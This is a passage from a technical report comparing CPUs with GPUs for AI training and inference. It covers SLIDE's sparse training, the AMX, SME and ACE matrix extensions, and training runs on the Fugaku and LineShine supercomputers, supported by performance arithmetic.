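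Most of the gain on Amazon-670K came from rearranging data in memory. A CPU fetches data from memory in blocks of 64 or 128 bytes and usually loads the next block as well. The original SLIDE scattered its training examples and weights around memory, which wasted much of each fetch. Daghaghi and colleagues stored them side by side, so data fetched for one thread was often ready for another.

### Was it the CPU or the algorithm?

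The original SLIDE did much worse in the 2021 tests than in 2019. On Amazon-670K, with 112 CPU cores, it was barely faster than the V100, and with 48 it was about 1.3 times slower. In 2019 it had been 2.7 times faster with 44 cores. Daghaghi and colleagues used a newer version of TensorFlow. They also raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024, because this increased accuracy from about 32% to over 35%. The original lead therefore depended heavily on the setup.

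The GPU was also suspiciously slow. In 2021, TensorFlow ran only 1.01 to 1.27 times as fast on the V100 as on the CPU servers. The V100's matrix units work on 16-bit numbers, but TensorFlow's automatic conversion changed less than 10% of the operations to 16 bits and gave no speedup, so the reported times come from runs without the conversion.

A rough calculation suggests that the 2019 run wasted most of the GPU's time. At six operations per weight per example, one pass through Amazon-670K takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations in the output layer. The V100's 32-bit peak is about 15 TFLOP/s, enough for one pass every 17 seconds, or more than 1,000 passes in 5.5 hours. Later experiments on the same data ran for about 10 passes. No program reaches peak speed, but a gap this large means that arithmetic was not the main limit on the GPU's speed.

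Daghaghi and colleagues did not try SLIDE's algorithm on a GPU, but Pan, Zhang and colleagues did in *G-SLIDE*, using an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018. For Amazon-670K, each pass through the data was 11.9 times as fast as with the original SLIDE on a 32-core server, and 25.6 times as fast as with TensorFlow on the same card. For WikiLSHTC-325K, it was 20.8 and 6.8 times as fast. G-SLIDE's final accuracy was about 90% of TensorFlow's.

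Most of SLIDE's advantage therefore came from the algorithm, which a GPU could use too. If the 2021 CPU version's speedups on the 112-core server carried over to Pan and colleagues' server, the gap would narrow, but the gaming card would still be about 1.7 times as fast on Amazon-670K and 7 times as fast on WikiLSHTC-325K. A method like this lowers the cost of training some networks, but it doesn't make the world's CPUs equal to its GPUs.

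Tom's Hardware noted in 2021 that nobody had published results for the V100's successor, the A100. *Distributed SLIDE* (Yan, Medini and colleagues, 2022) compared two CPU servers with an A100 running ordinary TensorFlow. The servers trained 4 times as fast as the A100 on Text8 but at the same speed on Amazon-670K. With a wider hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, the A100 reached the target accuracy on Amazon-670K in 54 minutes and the servers in 73. So by 2022 one newer GPU, without any shortcut, could match or beat two CPU servers on the task SLIDE was best known for.

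Yan and colleagues were more interested in idle cloud computers with slow connections. Splitting a model across machines normally means sending every activation between them, but SLIDE has to send only the active ones. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, their version of SLIDE was 66 to 80 times as fast as Horovod, a standard program for training on several machines. But the slow link had made Horovod more than 30 times slower than it was on a single machine. Their best result, from four machines, was only about 2.3 times as fast as Horovod on one machine, and eight machines were slower than four.

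### Transformers and mixture-of-experts

All of these networks are shallow, and more than 99% of their computation is in one large output layer. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, spread their computation over many layers. Llama 3 8B's output layer chooses among about 128,000 tokens but accounts for only about 7% of the multiplications for each token. By Amdahl's law, skipping that layer entirely would make the model at most 8% faster. To save much more, SLIDE would have to work on the dozens of layers inside the model.

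Shrivastava and Medini tried to extend the approach through a company, ThirdAI. It raised $6 million in September 2021 and, as InnovationMap reported, said its technology could make computing 15 times faster. Anyscale's *How ThirdAI Uses Ray for Parallel Training of Billion Parameter Neural Networks* describes the company's training software, BOLT, which also calculates only a small fraction of the activations for each input. In September 2023, ThirdAI (2023) announced BOLT2.5B, a language model with 2.5 billion parameters trained only on CPUs. The company compared it with GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. BOLT2.5B showed that a language model could be trained on CPUs alone, but it was far behind the frontier, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months earlier.

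The idea of using only part of the network for each input did carry over to large language models, in a form that suits GPUs. A mixture-of-experts model selects whole sub-networks, called experts, instead of individual neurons. Mixtral, for example, sends each token to two of eight experts in every layer. If a chip handles 8,000 tokens at a time, each expert receives about 2,000, which the chip can process together as one large matrix multiplication. An H100 needs only about 300 to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

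If the chip instead picked neurons individually at the rate SLIDE did on Amazon-670K, each neuron would receive about 36 of the 8,000 tokens, and the set would differ from neuron to neuron. The chip would skip far more arithmetic than with Mixtral, but it would lose the large, regular multiplications that make it fast. Mixture-of-experts models also need no hash tables, because a small extra layer learns during training which experts to choose.

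Daghaghi and colleagues cited a 137-billion-parameter Google network from 2017 as a sign that models were outgrowing GPU memory and that CPUs, with terabytes of memory, could take over from GPUs. That network was an early mixture-of-experts model. Developers dealt with the memory problem by spreading such models over many accelerators connected by fast links.

Shrivastava responds to the success of GPUs by arguing that hardware influences which algorithms people try. Tom's Hardware quotes him telling an interviewer that the industry was "fixated on one kind of improvement — faster matrix multiplications." Chen and colleagues add that specialized chips are a gamble because a change in the best algorithm could make them less useful. Pan and colleagues' experience gives some support to Shrivastava's argument. They found no GPU library that could handle SLIDE's irregular pattern of active neurons,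 so they had to write their own code, which researchers using conventional networks don't have to do.

But the preference for dense arithmetic also has a physical basis, because every processor loses a lot of time fetching data from memory. SLIDE's largest speedup on Amazon-670K after 2019, for example, came from arranging data so that the CPU could fetch it in an orderly way.

In 2026, SLIDE remains a sensible approach for shallow networks that choose among hundreds of thousands of products or labels, especially for someone who already has idle CPUs. It gives no reason to expect CPUs to replace GPUs in training large language models. CPU designers have followed GPU makers in adding circuits for dense matrix multiplication to their chips.

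## Matrix units inside CPUs: Intel AMX, Arm SME and x86 ACE

Intel has put matrix units in its main server processors since 2023. Apple's processors have them too, and in June 2026 Intel and AMD published a joint design, AI Compute Extensions (ACE), for everything from laptops to supercomputers. These units let a CPU do several times as many multiplications per second, but they don't make its memory faster, so the benefit ranges from almost nothing to several hundred percent, depending on the job.

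### From vectors to tiles

A processor's instruction set is the list of commands that programs can give it. Intel and AMD processors use the x86 instruction set, while phones, Apple's computers and a growing share of servers use a rival set from the British company Arm.

Vector instructions, like those in the 2021 version of SLIDE, save time and energy because the processor reads and decodes only one instruction for many pairs of numbers. Intel's AVX-512 works on 512-bit registers, which are storage slots inside the processor core, next to the arithmetic circuits. Each holds sixteen 32-bit numbers or sixty-four 8-bit ones. The AVX-512 instruction most useful for AI takes two registers of 8-bit numbers, multiplies the 64 pairs, and adds the products in groups of four to give 16 sums. Intel and AMD have agreed to make AVX10, essentially AVX-512 under a new name, standard in all their CPUs.

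Matrix multiplication uses each input number in many products, but a vector instruction uses each number only once. A program that has only vector instructions must therefore send the same numbers to the multipliers repeatedly.

Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) avoid much of this by holding whole blocks of a matrix inside the core. They first appeared in the Xeon server processors code-named Sapphire Rapids. Intel describes two parts: eight two-dimensional registers of 1 kilobyte each, which it calls tiles, and a multiplier that works on them. WikiChip's *Instruction Set Architecture* gives the operation for three tiles A, B and C:

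C[M][N] += A[M][K] × B[K][N]

The multiplier takes a block of M rows and K columns, multiplies it by a block of K rows and N columns, and adds the result to the values already in C. With 8-bit numbers, M and N can be 16 and K can be 64, so one instruction does 16 × 16 × 64 = 16,384 multiplications, 256 times as many as the vector instruction. The instruction takes many clock cycles, so the gain in speed is far smaller than 256-fold. The other format AMX supports is BF16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range as a 32-bit number with fewer digits of precision. A tile holds half as many BF16 numbers as 8-bit numbers.

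The number of tiles determines how often a program can reuse a block after loading it. With eight tiles, a program might keep four blocks of results, two blocks of A and two of B, so that four loads supply four multiplications. With 32 tiles, it could keep 16 blocks of results and four each of A and B. Eight loads would then supply 16 multiplications, which halves the number of loads per multiplication.

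In July 2026 Christian Ludloff, a specialist in the x86 instruction set, described 16-tile and 32-tile versions of AMX on the Linux developers' mailing list. His post, *x86 AMX/ACE with >8 tiles* (Ludloff, 2026), says that an implementation "has been running at large scale for some time." Phoronix's *Mysterious 16-Tile & 32-Tile AMX Implementations Talked Up For More Performance* notes that Intel's own chips have only eight tiles, and that Ludloff had earlier mentioned an x86 design from a company other than Intel or AMD. Nobody has named the company. The 32-tile version has a drawback for ordinary computing because each core may have to save 32 kilobytes of tile data when it switches programs. Ludloff expects users to run long calculations on it and switch rarely.

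### Outer products

Arm chose a different basic operation for its Scalable Matrix Extension (SME), which it disclosed in 2021. The outer product of two vectors multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. For (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5), it is a table of six products:

| | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 |

Five input numbers give six products in this example, but two vectors of 16 numbers give 256 products from 32 inputs. To multiply two matrices, a program takes the outer product of the first column of A and the first row of B, adds the outer product of the second column and the second row, and so on through the last column and row. The running total stays in a tile throughout. The earlier argument about arithmetic intensity, which concerned moving data from memory, also applies to the shorter path from registers to multipliers.

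SME takes its inputs from Arm's ordinary vector registers. According to Arm, it also has instructions that load and store parts of a tile directly, swapping rows and columns on the way if the program needs that. Apple had used outer products before it adopted SME. Zhou (2025), in *Performance Analysis of the Apple AMX Matrix Accelerator*, studied its earlier matrix unit, which Apple left largely undocumented, so that most programmers could reach it only through Apple's own software library. (Apple's unit is also known as AMX but has nothing to do with Intel's.)

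ACE brings the outer product to x86. It was developed by the x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group, which Intel and AMD set up in October 2024 to keep their instruction sets compatible. HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions* reports that ACE is incompatible with AMX and that most of the named contributors work for AMD. Many people had expected the group simply to rename AMX and extend it to AMD's chips. Both designs have eight tiles, each with 16 rows of 512 bits, and differ mainly in where the inputs come from. AMX multiplies one tile by another, whereas ACE takes its inputs from ordinary AVX registers and puts only the results in a tile, according to the x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group's *AI Compute Extensions (ACE) Specification* (2026). This leaves all eight tiles free for results and lets programmers prepare the inputs with the vector instructions they already use.

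### An ACE instruction, step by step

An 8-bit ACE outer product starts with two 512-bit registers, A and B. Each holds 64 numbers, which the processor reads as a matrix of 16 rows and 4 columns. For every row i of A and every row j of B, it multiplies the four pairs of numbers, adds the products, and adds that sum to cell (i, j) of the tile:

C[i][j] += A[i][1]×B[j][1] + A[i][2]×B[j][2] + A[i][3]×B[j][3] + A[i][4]×B[j][4]

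If row 3 of A is (1, 2, 0, 3) and row 5 of B is (2, 1, 4, 1), the sum of the products is 2 + 2 + 0 + 3 = 7, and the processor adds 7 to the cell in row 3, column 5. It does the same for all 16 × 16 = 256 cells. Each cell takes four multiplications, so one instruction does 1,024 multiplications.

| | AVX10 vector instruction | ACE outer product |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Two 512-bit registers | Two 512-bit registers |
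| Times it uses each input number | 1 | 16 |
| Multiplications | 64 | 1,024 |
| Sums produced | 16 | 256 |

Mujtaba reports in *AMD & Intel's ACE Partnership Significantly Boosts AI Performance* that the 16-fold difference is the headline figure in Intel and AMD's white paper, which calls it "compute density." A program running a language model repeats the instruction many times before it needs the tile's contents. For example, Llama 3 8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, so applying 16 neurons to 16 tokens takes 16 × 16 × 4,096 multiplications, or about a million. That requires 1,024 ACE instructions, compared with 16,384 vector instructions.

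With only one token to process, as when a chatbot writes an answer for a single user, 15 of the 16 rows of A are empty. The processor still performs all 1,024 multiplications, but only 64 are useful, the same number as with a vector instruction.

The June specification covers multiplication of 8-bit numbers and BF16. Some of the 8-bit formats are block-scaled, meaning a group of numbers shares a scaling factor. The factor lets short numbers represent very large or very small values, and ACE stores these factors in a separate 1,024-bit register. HWCooling finds only conversion instructions for 4-bit numbers, so a program would have to expand them before multiplying, as on the H100. The x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group's *ACE v2 / AVX10.3 Architecture Specification* (2026), from October, adds outer products for ordinary 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits,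 so the second version is useful well beyond AI.

### Measured speed

No ACE chip exists yet, so the best evidence on what matrix units do for an x86 CPU comes from AMX. Hyungyo Kim and colleagues measured AMX's throughput in 2025 for LIA, a program that splits running a language model between a CPU and one GPU. *DualPace* (Lin, Wu and Chow, 2026), which describes a later system of the same kind, reports their results as 20 TFLOP/s on Sapphire Rapids and 40 TFLOP/s on Granite Rapids, a newer Xeon. These were up to 4.5 and 9 times the throughput of AVX-512, respectively.

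| Processor | 16-bit arithmetic, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|
| AVX-512, implied by the ratios | about 4.4, measured |
| Sapphire Rapids with AMX | 20, measured |
| Granite Rapids with AMX | 40, measured |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989, peak |
| NVIDIA GB300 | about 2,500, peak |

Both ratios imply the same AVX-512 baseline of about 4.4 TFLOP/s, so the ninefold figure seems to compare the newer chip's AMX with the older chip's AVX-512. If so, some of the ninefold gain comes from Granite Rapids having more cores. The 4.5-fold figure better reflects the matrix unit's own contribution.

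GPUs remain much faster. At 80% of its peak, an H100 is about 20 times as fast as Granite Rapids and 40 times as fast as Sapphire Rapids, and a GB300 would be about 50 times as fast as Granite Rapids. Kim and colleagues found a smaller gap in a direct comparison, where Sapphire Rapids ran compute-bound multiplications at 4 to 11% of the H100's speed. The GPU was probably well below its peak on the smaller matrices. On memory-bound work, the CPU reached 15 to 35% of the GPU's speed, because the chips differ less in memory speed than in arithmetic speed.

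Lin and colleagues ran their own tests on cheaper hardware, a 12-core Sapphire Rapids processor and an RTX 4090 gaming card. For two of the main multiplications in Llama 3.1 8B, the CPU using AVX-512 could be nearly 100 times slower than the card, but only about 10 times slower using AMX.

Intel advertises much larger gains, such as "up to 14x better training and inference" than on Xeons from two generations earlier. One of its examples is a 10.7-fold speedup in speech recognition, but the new processor used BF16 while the old one used 32-bit numbers. The shorter numbers and newer processor account for part of that gain, some of which customers would have got without AMX.

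### When the extra arithmetic helps

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) compared a language model's performance with AMX switched on and off as part of *Confidential LLM Inference*, a study mainly of the overhead of encrypting a model's memory against snooping by a cloud provider. They ran Llama 2 7B in BF16, with prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, on a server with two 60-core Emerald Rapids processors, the generation between Sapphire Rapids and Granite Rapids. AMX improved performance by 1 to 4% at small batch sizes and by hundreds of percent at large ones.

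The roofline rule explains both results. A processor with eight memory modules, each making 4.8 billion transfers of 8 bytes a second, can read about 307 gigabytes per second. The table applies this speed, along with Kim and colleagues' figures for Sapphire Rapids, to Llama 3 8B, whose weights take up 16 gigabytes. It leaves out attention and the key-value cache.

| Task | Time to read the weights | Arithmetic with AVX-512 | Arithmetic with AMX | Overall gain from AMX |
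|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write one token for one user | 52 ms | 3.6 ms | 0.8 ms | None |
| Write one token for each of 64 users | 52 ms | 230 ms | 51 ms | 4.4 times |
| Read a 2,000-token prompt | 52 ms | 7,200 ms | 1,600 ms | 4.5 times |

With one user, the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 90% of the time even without AMX. AMX starts to help at a batch size of about 14, where AVX-512 becomes the bottleneck, and its advantage peaks at about 65, where AMX becomes compute-bound too. Chrapek and colleagues found the bend in their BF16 throughput curve at a batch size of 64. The close match is partly luck, since their processor was a different model, but the pattern fits the rule.

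Adding cores runs into the same limit. In Chrapek and colleagues' tests, throughput grew up to about 32 cores and then hardly at all, because the memory could not supply data any faster.

Software can badly distort these comparisons. Intel's software had no AVX version of its 8-bit routines, so switching AMX off for 8-bit numbers left the processor running unsuitable code. This raised the time per token by as much as 1,700%, which would make AMX look 18 times as fast. With AMX available, Intel's own library, which is tuned for AMX, ran the model about twice as fast as the widely used Hugging Face software on the same processor.

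For a buyer choosing new hardware for dense arithmetic, a CPU with AMX still has much worse price-performance than a GPU. The 60-core Emerald Rapids processor listed at $10,710. Even if it matched the 40 TFLOP/s of the newer Granite Rapids, an H100 bought for $28,000 and running at 80% of its peak would do more than seven times as much arithmetic per dollar. Intel's better argument is that many companies already own Xeons in servers they bought for other work, so the matrix unit costs them nothing extra.

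### What a matrix unit costs in silicon

A matrix unit takes up chip area that could have gone to more cores or larger caches. XPU.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* puts an AMX unit at 12% of the combined area of a core and its two nearest caches. About a quarter of the unit is tile storage and the rest is multipliers, or about 3% and 9% of that area. A server that runs databases or websites leaves the whole unit unused.

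XPU.pub expects ACE to add only about 3%, the same share as AMX's tile storage alone, because an ACE chip doesn't need new multipliers. The specification defines the result of an outer product but leaves the circuitry to each chip's designers. They can build 1,024 multipliers and fill the tile at once, or reuse the 64 that the vector instruction already needs and fill it one row at a time. In the second case, an ACE instruction does 16 times the work of a vector instruction but takes 16 times as many steps, so the processor's peak speed stays the same. It still saves some energy and has fewer instructions to decode.

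For this reason, the 16-fold density doesn't imply a 16-fold speedup, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD's new ACE CPU extensions* cautions against assuming one. But it predicts that Intel and AMD will devote more silicon to matrix arithmetic in future designs. AMX gives a rough idea of what they could gain. Its multipliers take up 9% of the core and helped make dense multiplication up to 4.5 times as fast.

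XPU.pub doubts that more multipliers would help ACE much and predicts that AI models "will speed up only modestly." ACE has no instructions that load or store a whole tile, and a program must copy results to vector registers one row at a time to use them. XPU.pub argues that this copying takes so long that filling the tile faster would gain little.

The strength of this argument depends on how long the results stay in the tile. In the Llama 3 8B example, the processor performs 1,024 outer products before it has to copy out 16 rows, so copying adds little time even if each outer product takes a single step. Attention in that model uses shorter lists, of 128 numbers, so the processor would copy out 16 rows after only 32 outer products, and copying would take a large part of the time. XPU.pub's prediction of a modest speedup is still plausible for the basic version of ACE, but mainly because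 that version adds no multipliers.

Arm and IBM save area in another way, by letting several cores share one matrix unit. Apple typically has one for each cluster of cores. XPU.pub considers sharing the better design, since few programs use matrix arithmetic on many cores at once, and those that do need more throughput than ACE is likely to give. A shared unit can be large without adding 12% to every core. HWCooling thinks x86 designers might yet share ACE units too.

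### Purpose and release dates

Intel and AMD present ACE as a standard that programmers can rely on. Many laptops contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a small accelerator separate from the CPU, but these differ between makers. With ACE, developers of AI software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow could write one version of their code for every new x86 machine. Intel and AMD say support for both, and for the numerical library NumPy, is under way. TechSpot reports that ACE is not meant to replace GPUs in large-scale training. It suits small models, machines without a good GPU, and tasks that need a quick answer, where sending data to a GPU and back would take longer than the calculation. XPU.pub is skeptical about demand, at least on PCs, because no popular Windows program yet needs the kind of arithmetic ACE speeds up.

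ACE will also take years to arrive. The October specification describes products still in the design phase, under plans that may change. AMD has promised a "new Matrix Engine" for Zen 7, a future generation of its processors. According to Overclock3D's *AMD and Intel confirm "ACE" AI Compute Extensions for x86*, this will probably be the debut of ACE, but AMD has not confirmed it. HWCooling expects Zen 7 in 2028 and finds no clear date for Intel. The Russian site PlayGround.ru, in *AMD и Intel опубликовали спецификации ACE v2 и AVX10.3*, gives 2028 to 2029 for the first processors with ACE v2.

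## Fugaku-LLM and LineShine: training without GPUs

Researchers have trained AI models with billions of parameters on two supercomputers that contain no GPUs. A Japanese team used Fugaku to train a language model that it released in 2024. LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, is newer and far faster, and its CPUs contain the outer-product matrix units that Arm designed. It has ranked first since June 2026 on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Its best measured speed in AI training, though, is only about equal to that of 3,900 H100s.

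### Fugaku-LLM

Seven Japanese universities, companies and institutes built Fugaku-LLM, which has 13 billion parameters. According to Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024), heavy investment in language models had caused a worldwide shortage of GPUs, and the team wanted to show that Fugaku's CPUs could do the job. They trained the model on 380 billion tokens, with Japanese making up about 60% of the data, and used 13,824 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes. (A node is one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer.)

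Much of the team's work went into adapting Megatron-DeepSpeed, software that splits training across many processors, to Fujitsu's 48-core chips and Fugaku's network. Matrix multiplication became six times as fast and communication three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, training as a whole must have sped up by less than six times. The gains also mean that the earlier software had left most of the machine's speed unused.

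The standard estimate gives the size of the job:

6 × 13 billion parameters × 380 billion tokens ≈ 3 × 10²² FLOP

1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and would finish training Fugaku-LLM in about 21 hours. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released a month before Fugaku-LLM, took more than 200 times as much computation to train.

Fugaku's processors have no matrix units. Each peaks at 3.4 TFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers and twice that with 32-bit ones, so the 13,824 nodes together have about the same peak at 32 bits as 95 H100s have at 16 bits. Training in 32-bit arithmetic would have taken nearly four days even if every processor had run at full speed throughout. The model still averaged 5.5 on a Japanese chatbot test, the highest score at the time among open models that Japanese developers had trained on their own data.

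### The LX2 processor

LineShine's processor, the LX2, is much more like a GPU than Fugaku's processor is. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) says that hardware development began in 2023 and that the builders have not disclosed who manufactures the chip or how. *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* (Peddie) attributes the chip to Huawei, which is plausible because LineShine's software includes Huawei's mathematical library.

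An LX2 has 304 cores on two dies, and every core has its own matrix unit. According to Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps detailed notes on supercomputers, each unit can take two vectors of eight 64-bit numbers and complete their outer product in one clock cycle. That makes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. At 1.55 billion cycles a second, the whole chip reaches

304 cores × 1.55 billion cycles × 128 operations ≈ 60.3 TFLOP/s

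With shorter numbers it is faster, but by less than a GPU.

| | LX2 | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit matrix arithmetic, peak | 60.3 TFLOP/s | 67 TFLOP/s |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic, peak | 240 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s |
| High-bandwidth memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Speed of that memory | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Power | 690 W | 700 W |

The LX2 and the H100 are close in 64-bit arithmetic speed, memory speed and power use, but the H100 is four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. The LX2's high-bandwidth memory is about 13 times as fast as the eight ordinary memory modules in a Xeon server.

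Each LX2 also has 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which is much slower than its high-bandwidth memory. By the roofline rule, a 16-bit calculation must do 60 operations per byte to use the chip fully when the data come from high-bandwidth memory, compared with 295 on the H100. When the data come from ordinary memory, which Lockwood lists at a measured 125 gigabytes per second per die, the LX2 needs about 960. The chip is therefore easy to keep busy as long as the data fit in the 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and very hard after that. Those 32 gigabytes are also split into eight pieces, one for each cluster of 38 cores. A core can read its own cluster's piece at 450 gigabytes per second, but a piece attached to the node's other processor at only 45.

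Published figures for LineShine's size differ. TOP500 (2026) lists 13,789,440 cores, which is exactly the number in 22,680 nodes with two LX2 CPUs each. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a simulation of the human brain on LineShine, gives the same number of nodes. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* reported 20,480 CPUs, but that is the number of nodes in the largest AI training test, which used 40,960 CPUs.

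### A record in double precision

TOP500 ranks computers by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark in which the machine solves an enormous set of linear equations in double precision (64-bit numbers). LineShine scored 2.198 exaflop/s, or 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). This was about 80% of its theoretical peak, and no earlier machine on the list had passed 2 exaflop/s. LineShine drew 42.2 megawatts, while El Capitan, the American machine it displaced from first place, scores 1.809 exaflop/s on 29.7 megawatts. LineShine is still first on the November 2026 list, and the rest of the top ten is also unchanged.

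The record run solved 37.6 million equations in 4.5 hours. It took about 3.6 × 10²² operations, somewhat more than the entire training of Fugaku-LLM, but AI developers rarely use operations of that kind.

A 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits. Many scientific simulations need that precision because each step starts from the result of the one before, so rounding errors can build up. Dongarra describes a simulation of turbulent flow that ran for 1.5 million steps on LineShine, with the critical calculations in 64 bits. Neural networks don't need this precision, so AI chip designers have devoted most of their silicon to arithmetic on shorter numbers.

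A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, is closer to AI work. The machine solves the same kind of equations mostly with low-precision numbers, then corrects the answer until it is as accurate as a double-precision one. LineShine ranks fourth on this benchmark.

| System | Double precision, exaflop/s | Mixed precision, exaflop/s | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times |
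| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times |

LineShine could not have gained much more, because the LX2's 16-bit peak is only four times its 64-bit peak, compared with about 15 times on the H100.

The main TOP500 ranking can be misleading for AI. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, uses H100s and scores 0.561 exaflop/s in double precision, about a quarter of LineShine's result. Reaching that score takes at least 8,400 H100s at 67 TFLOP/s each. If those GPUs trained a model at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would sustain 3.3 exaflop/s, more than twice the best reported speed for AI training on LineShine.

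The newest AI chips would do even worse in the ranking. NVIDIA cut the GB300's double-precision speed to a little over 1 TFLOP/s to make room for low-precision circuits. A data center with a million GB300s would have a double-precision peak of about half LineShine's score, but a 16-bit peak of about 2,500 exaflop/s.

Most of the largest AI installations don't appear on the TOP500. Only 27 new systems joined the list in November 2026, the fewest since it began in 1993. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes the low number to how much new hardware goes to AI data centers instead.

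### Training at 1.54 exaflop/s

The best evidence on LineShine as an AI training machine comes from *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a way to compress satellite images, which pile up faster than scientists can move or store them. A small program compresses each image by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and a large model on the ground then reconstructs it using what it has learned from past images of that part of the Earth. In one example, 652 terabytes of images shrink to 139 gigabytes.

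The reconstruction model is a transformer with about 6 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues sustained 1.54 exaflop/s while training it in BF16 on 20,480 nodes, which was 15.7% of the nodes' theoretical peak. This figure includes the time for communication and reading data. Their higher figure of 2.16 exaflop/s counts only the time the processors spent on the forward and backward passes.

Both figures come from short tests of 20 training steps, with the first ten discarded as a warm-up. A step took about 5 seconds on one node. The full-scale test was 76% as efficient, which implies that each step took about 6.5 seconds and the whole test about two minutes. A real training run lasts weeks, and hardware failures and restarts would lower the average.

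Reaching this speed took a lot of programming. Zhang and colleagues started from the chip vendor's mathematical library and timed one training step on a single node after each improvement.

| Version of the software | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Vendor's library | 51.3 |
| + choosing which data go in high-bandwidth memory | 26.3 |
| + new code for the matrix and vector units | 7.7 |
| + faster communication | 6.1 |
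| + less waiting for PyTorch | 5.0 |

The first change alone nearly halved the time, as the difference in speed between the LX2's two memories would suggest. The fast memory was too small to hold everything, so the team measured which operations benefited most from it. In the forward pass, they reserved it for the results of attention. In the backward pass, where most data are short-lived, they used it for nearly everything but moved the adjustments to the weights to ordinary memory.

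The largest gain came from the matrix code. Zhang and colleagues wrote two versions, one for tall matrices and one for wide ones, and sized the blocks to fit in the caches. PyTorch's preparation before each operation, such as allocating memory, took about 24% of the time on the LX2. A GPU can calculate while the CPU beside it prepares the next operation. On LineShine the same processor does both jobs, so the team gave the preparation its own thread, which cut the overhead to 1.9%.

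Altogether, training became 10.3 times as fast on the same hardware. With ordinary software, LX2s would have delivered about a tenth of that performance.

Even after this work, 15.7% of the peak is low. Zhang and colleagues list earlier large training runs. The best, on 12,288 of NVIDIA's A100 GPUs, used 55% of the peak and sustained 2.17 exaflop/s, so a cluster of GPUs released in 2020 has trained faster than LineShine. But another GPU run, on 6,144 H100s, used only 23% of the peak and sustained 1.42 exaflop/s. The only other CPU run on the list, a cosmology model trained on 16,384 Fujitsu processors of the kind in Fugaku, used about 2% of the peak and was some 700 times slower than LineShine.

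Zhang and colleagues also argue that using the full machine makes training itself work better. Starting from the same partly trained model, the full machine reached a given accuracy in 50 steps, while four nodes had not reached it after more than 5,000. Each step on the full machine, though, covers about 5,000 times as many images, so its 50 steps processed about 50 times as much data as 5,000 steps on four nodes. LineShine saved a great deal of time, but the result doesn't show that the model learned more from each image.

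*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) also describes AI training on LineShine, in this case of models that predict the forces between atoms. Dongarra reports that teams using LineShine made 14 submissions related to the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, and that several involved AI. Most of these AI projects combine AI with scientific simulation. A chip with strong 64-bit arithmetic and no separate GPU to copy data to and from is a reasonable choice for that kind of work.

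### How many GPUs is that?

An H100 at 40% of its peak does about 396 TFLOP/s, so LineShine's training speed converts as follows:

1.54 × 10¹⁸ / (0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 3,900 H100s

Since the test used 40,960 LX2s, one H100 does the work of about ten of them, for nearly the same power per chip.

Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and would train about 385 times as fast as LineShine if its chips also ran at 40% utilization. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that Epoch AI counted 15.8 million H100-equivalents across the 96 largest known sites. At the same utilization, their combined training speed would be about 4,000 times LineShine's measured speed.

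Assumptions more favorable to LineShine don't change the conclusion. If H100s ran at only 23% of their peak, LineShine would match about 6,800 of them. If better software raised all 22,680 of its nodes to 40% of peak, it would match about 11,000 H100s, still less than 1% of Colossus 2.

At 1.54 exaflop/s, LineShine could do the computation for Llama 3 70B in about 47 days, if a model ten times the size of Zhang and colleagues' ran as efficiently. It probably wouldn't, since efficiency at 4,096 nodes was 80% for their 3-billion-parameter model but only 70% for their 8-billion-parameter one. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 16 times as large as Llama 3 70B's, would take two years on LineShine and about two days on Colossus 2.

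### Export controls and CPUs

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and some commentators treat LineShine as evidence that CPUs offer a way around the restrictions. They argue that if rules aimed at GPUs don't cover CPUs, China can put matrix units in CPUs and train its models on those. Tom's Hardware attributes China's recent CPU-only supercomputers largely to the American bans on GPUs. Peddie writes that LineShine "proves export controls didn't stop China's HPC [high-performance computing] ambitions."

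China built the world's fastest double-precision machine without American GPUs, and it can train models with billions of parameters. But limiting what American companies may sell doesn't by itself stop China from making its own chips, whether CPUs or GPUs. LineShine is therefore evidence about Chinese manufacturing, but not strong evidence about whether the export rules have a gap for CPUs.

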